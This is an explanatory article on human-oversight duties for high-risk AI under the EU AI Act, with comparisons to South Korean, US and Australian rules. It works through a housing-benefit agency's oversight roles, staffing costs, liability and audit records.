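The developer of the housing benefit model might have to tell the agency that the model makes more mistakes on claimants with irregular earnings, and explain whether a score of 82 is a probability or a rank. The model also needs a safe way to halt. If a caseworker stops it halfway through a batch, existing claimants should probably keep receiving their money until someone has looked at their cases.

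The item on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only awareness. A developer could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, although the experiments Green reviewed suggest it is not.

The list does not require a person to approve each output. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, but the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A caseworker who monitors refusals and can halt them could satisfy these requirements. An arrangement in which nobody looked at anything until a claimant complained would be harder to defend, because overseers must be able to monitor the system as it runs. Article 14 therefore seems to set its minimum at about the third role on the scale, supervision.

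Adding a caseworker does not free the developer from these duties. Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, but the AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

### Two people for each biometric match

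Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 requires human approval before a deployer acts on a system's output.

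A second check helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9% of false matches (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer can see that the first has said yes, or both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figure could be close to 30%. The word "separately" addresses the first problem but not the second.

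The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a false identification can lead to arrest or detention. A stadium looking for banned fans might need two people to review each identification, while the police outside might need only the Act's ordinary oversight.

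Police face other limits when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They also may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output.

### What the deployer must provide

Those police rules are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which mostly concerns ordinary deployers. It requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

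The article does not set a minimum time per case, a ratio of staff to decisions or a qualification for overseers. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources in carrying out the measures the developer has specified. An agency with 2,000 claims a day could therefore assign two overseers or thirty, and a regulator would have to argue about what "necessary" means.

The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must tell claimants that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. As a public body, it may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

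The agency must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists human oversight measures among the things this assessment must describe. The agency would thus have to set out its oversight arrangements in writing, and an auditor could later compare them with what the caseworkers do.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short for benefits decisions. If a claimant reaches a tribunal after eight months, the agency may already have lawfully deleted the record of how the model processed her claim. A careful agency would therefore keep logs until every deadline for appeal has passed.

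Some deployers also have the developer's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool, or creating an agent, for a high-risk purpose. If the agency set up a general chatbot to decide housing claims, it would have to meet Article 14 itself, and it could not assume that the company that made the chatbot had designed it for a caseworker to oversee.

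### Dates, guidelines and an unfinished standard

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* sets out, and both articles are in those sections. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III of the Act, including benefits, recruitment and biometric identification, which originally had to comply by 2 August 2026;
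- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. It also softened a related duty, so developers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure it. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have training.

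There is still little official guidance on oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. In them, the Commission promises later guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of developers and deployers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

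Harmonised standards could settle more of the detail, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects for which European standards bodies are writing them. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The first standard to reach that stage seems to be one on quality management, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists as applicable from 14 October 2026.

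The oversight standard was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft in August and took comments until 7 October. The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggest the standard will be more specific than the Act. It has sections on how quickly overseers must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overseer overload, and testing for automation bias. For biometric systems, it covers ways to keep the two reviewers independent.

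The draft sorts general oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approval before each output takes effect, which fits a reading of Article 14 as mainly about supervision. DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it may be less useful to an agency deciding how many caseworkers it needs.

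That agency could also consult ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which applies to all types of organisation and was in its final stages in June 2026. Following it would not bring the legal presumption that comes with following a harmonised European standard.

Any standard has to specify what counts as proof of compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button, but only a test with caseworkers can show whether they press it when they should. Even then, a result from one agency may not hold in another with half the staff.

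### South Korea, the United States and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also makes human oversight a legal duty. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI must have people manage and supervise it, and must keep records of the measures they take. The duty covers companies that develop AI and those that build it into their own services. Unlike the EU Act, the statute does not list what supervisors must be able to do.

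In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for the federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21. It told agencies to provide suitable human oversight for high-impact uses and to train the people who operate the systems. Where appropriate, agencies also had to offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. This went further than Articles 14 and 26, which contain no right of appeal. However, the memorandum was an executive instruction that a later memorandum can replace, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive its requirements in particular cases.

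Australia's technical standard for government AI gives the most practical detail of the three. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 10*, agencies "must" define human oversight and control mechanisms, including when the system should refer a case to a person for approval and when it should hand over control completely. Agencies also have to define how authorised staff can override the system in time, and record inputs and outputs that may cause harm so that someone can examine the errors later.

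One item in the Australian standard addresses inattention more directly than the EU Act does. Under it, agencies identify situations in which a supervisor might become disengaged and design the system to attract her attention. For example, a benefits dashboard could make the supervisor answer a question about an unusual refusal instead of showing a constant green light. The standard lets each agency decide which cases need a person, and it applies only to government.

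### What each role needs

These rules mostly describe oversight in general, but a caseworker who decides claims needs different tools from one who watches a dashboard. The entries below are our own, written for the housing benefit.

| Role | Interface | Logs | Training | Contract with the developer | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decides | Full file, with the model's answer hidden until she records her own | Both answers and her reasons | Benefits law, and regular practice without the model | Access to the evidence behind each output | To someone other than the caseworker |
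| 2. Approves | Full file beside the draft; confirming and changing take equal effort | Time spent, documents opened, changes made | The model's weak spots and automation bias | A technical block on letters that nobody has approved | To someone who did not approve the decision |
| 3. Supervises | Refusal rates, alerts and a stop control | Alerts, responses and reaction times | Reading trends; practice in stopping the system | Warning of updates; help after a halt | Needed for single errors that trends don't show |
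| 4. Reviews on request | Claimant's letter, full file and power to change the outcome | Request, new evidence, result and waiting time | Benefits law and interviewing | Logs that last as long as the right to appeal | This role is the first appeal; a tribunal comes next |
| 5. Sets the terms | Audit results and error rates by type of claimant | Limits chosen, reasons and who agreed to them | Statistics, law and the system's risks | Rights to audit and to withdraw without a penalty | To courts, parliament or an ombudsman |

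An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract deserves attention early. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends writing oversight requirements into procurement documents and defining them separately for each system, even when systems are technically similar. For example, a caseworker who approves refusals needs to see which bank deposits the model counted as income. If the contract doesn't cover this, the developer can charge for it later or refuse to provide it.

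Strong human roles do not remove the need for appeals. A claimant whose caseworker misread a tenancy agreement has as much reason to complain as one whose claim a model rejected.

### What 2,000 claims a day would cost

The human role also determines the wage bill. Suppose the agency receives 2,000 claims a day and refuses 30% of them, claimants contest 5% of all decisions, and each caseworker can spend seven hours a day on files.

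| Arrangement | Claims people read | Minutes each | Hours a day | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 2,000 | 6 | 200 | About 29 |
| Approve refusals only | 600 | 6 | 60 | About 9 |
| Approve refusals, with more time | 600 | 15 | 150 | About 21 |
| Review contested decisions only | 100 | 30 | 50 | About 7 |

Approving everything takes four times as many hours as reviewing on request. If a caseworker costs £45,000 a year, the extra 22 people would cost about £1 million a year. Under any of the arrangements, the agency would need roughly a fifth more staff to cover holidays and sickness.

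In the middle rows, approving every refusal at six minutes each takes only ten hours a day more than reviewing contested decisions. An agency that calls approval unaffordable may therefore have costed only the version in which people also approve payments. Six minutes is not long for a refusal, though, and at 15 minutes most of the saving over approving every decision disappears. If claimants contested 20% of decisions, review on request would take 200 hours, the same as approving everything.

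Review on request also moves some of the work to claimants. If each of the 100 people who contest a decision each day spends three hours collecting documents and writing letters, together they spend 300 hours, more than the 200 staff hours that full approval takes. No agency's budget includes this time. Approval would not save all of it, since some people would contest decisions that a caseworker had approved, but an agency that counts only its own hours will underestimate the work that the weaker role requires.

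A staffing plan based on averages can fail on busy days. If 3,000 claims arrive after a rent increase, the 29 approvers have about four minutes for each instead of six, which weakens the oversight without anyone deciding to weaken it.

The stop control also requires enough staff to decide claims without the model. If a caseworker halts the model and each claim then takes 45 minutes by hand, 29 caseworkers can decide about 270 claims a day and 7 can decide about 65, while the other claimants wait. An agency with only seven caseworkers would find it very hard to suspend a faulty system for a week, even if Article 26 required it to, and managers may discourage staff from using the stop control. When deciding how many caseworkers to employ, an agency therefore has to consider how long it could manage without the model, as well as how many files caseworkers read on a normal day.

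### Who is to blame when oversight fails?

Suppose a caseworker approves a wrongful refusal because the model treated a funeral loan as income, and a tenant loses her flat. The AI Act places its duties on the developer and the agency, not on the caseworker. If the screen showed only total income and the caseworker couldn't see the deposits, the developer may have breached Article 14. If the caseworker could open the deposits with one click but the agency gave her 40 seconds for each file, the agency may have breached Article 26. A large company that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

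A fine does not compensate the tenant. She would usually appeal against the refusal and claim any damages from the agency under national law. She has little hope of recovering money from the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, makes software developers liable for defects even without fault, but it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a wrongly refused benefit. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

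Inside the agency, the caseworker is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, and the AI Act does not clearly prevent it. Blaming her is fair only if she had the time, the documents and a working override.

A developer may prefer rules that place the duty on the deployer's overseer because they cost the developer less. Writing "a trained person must check every output" in the instructions costs almost nothing, whereas building a screen that shows the evidence, or reducing the model's errors, may take months of engineering. Article 14 partly allows this by letting the developer meet its oversight duty through measures that the deployer carries out. When a caseworker then misses an error, the developer can cite those instructions.

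The total cost to society may be much higher. If 50 agencies each hire 29 people to catch the same fault, they employ 1,450 people to work around something the developer could have fixed once.

This argument rests on incentives, not on evidence of what developers have lobbied for. The incentives are also mixed, because a product that needs 29 approvers is hard to sell, which gives developers a reason to make checking easy or unnecessary. It is reasonable for deployers to carry part of the duty too, since only the agency can hire caseworkers, set their quotas and protect them when they disagree with the model. It is sensible for each organisation to answer for what it controls, and the draft European standard has a section on limiting how much risk developers may leave for deployers' measures to handle.

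Deployers can in turn pass the duty down to their staff. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) observes that the overseer is often an existing employee, and argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. If the agency adds approvals to a caseworker's existing job but still judges her by the number of claims she closes, every override counts against her, and the authority that Article 26 requires her to have is only nominal.

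### Records that show whether the role is real

A separate article on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes between a policy's description of a control, the mechanism that makes the control work, and the evidence that it worked. "A caseworker reviews every refusal" is a description. The mechanism is the software that holds back the refusal letter until she has reviewed it, along with the time, information and freedom she needs to say no. Deployers often lack the evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists documentation of human oversight among the common gaps.

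A record of approvals alone is weak evidence because it shows that someone clicked but not what they read. The agency needs several records that an auditor can compare.

| Record | What a working role looks like | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Close to the error rate that a blind audit finds, with changes in the right cases | Far below the error rate, or changes that are mostly wrong |
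| Time per case | Longer for refusals and complicated files | The same few seconds for every file, or less whenever the queue grows |
| Documents opened | Payslips, letters and tenancy agreements | Only the model's summary |
| Results on seeded errors | Most wrong outputs caught and few right ones changed | Serious errors missed, or everything overturned |
| Response to bad results | A changed quota, screen or model | The same result month after month |

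Seeded errors are the clearest test, but the agency needs enough of them. If approvers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If they catch 70 of 100, the margin falls to about 9 points. If the agency planted 20 test files a day among its 2,000 claims, half with a wrong recommendation and half with a right one, it would have 100 seeded errors after ten working days. Reading the test files would take two hours of staff time a day, or 1% of the total. Judging each of the 29 approvers to the same precision would take more than a year, so the results are better suited to checking the arrangement than to ranking staff.

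Some failures would still be hard to see. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A caseworker who pasted each file into a chatbot could leave normal reading times and plausible written reasons. Seeded errors would expose her if the chatbot made the same mistakes as the model. If it didn't, her results might look excellent even though no person had considered the claims.

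Agencies are least likely to keep records of how they responded to bad test results, and those records may be the most revealing. Suppose tests show in March that approvers catch two in ten wrongful refusals. An agency that treats approval as a safeguard would act on the result, for example by halving the approvers' quota in April and testing again. If it files the result and carries on, it has written evidence that its safeguard doesn't work, and after December 2027 a regulator could ask why it did not suspend the system.
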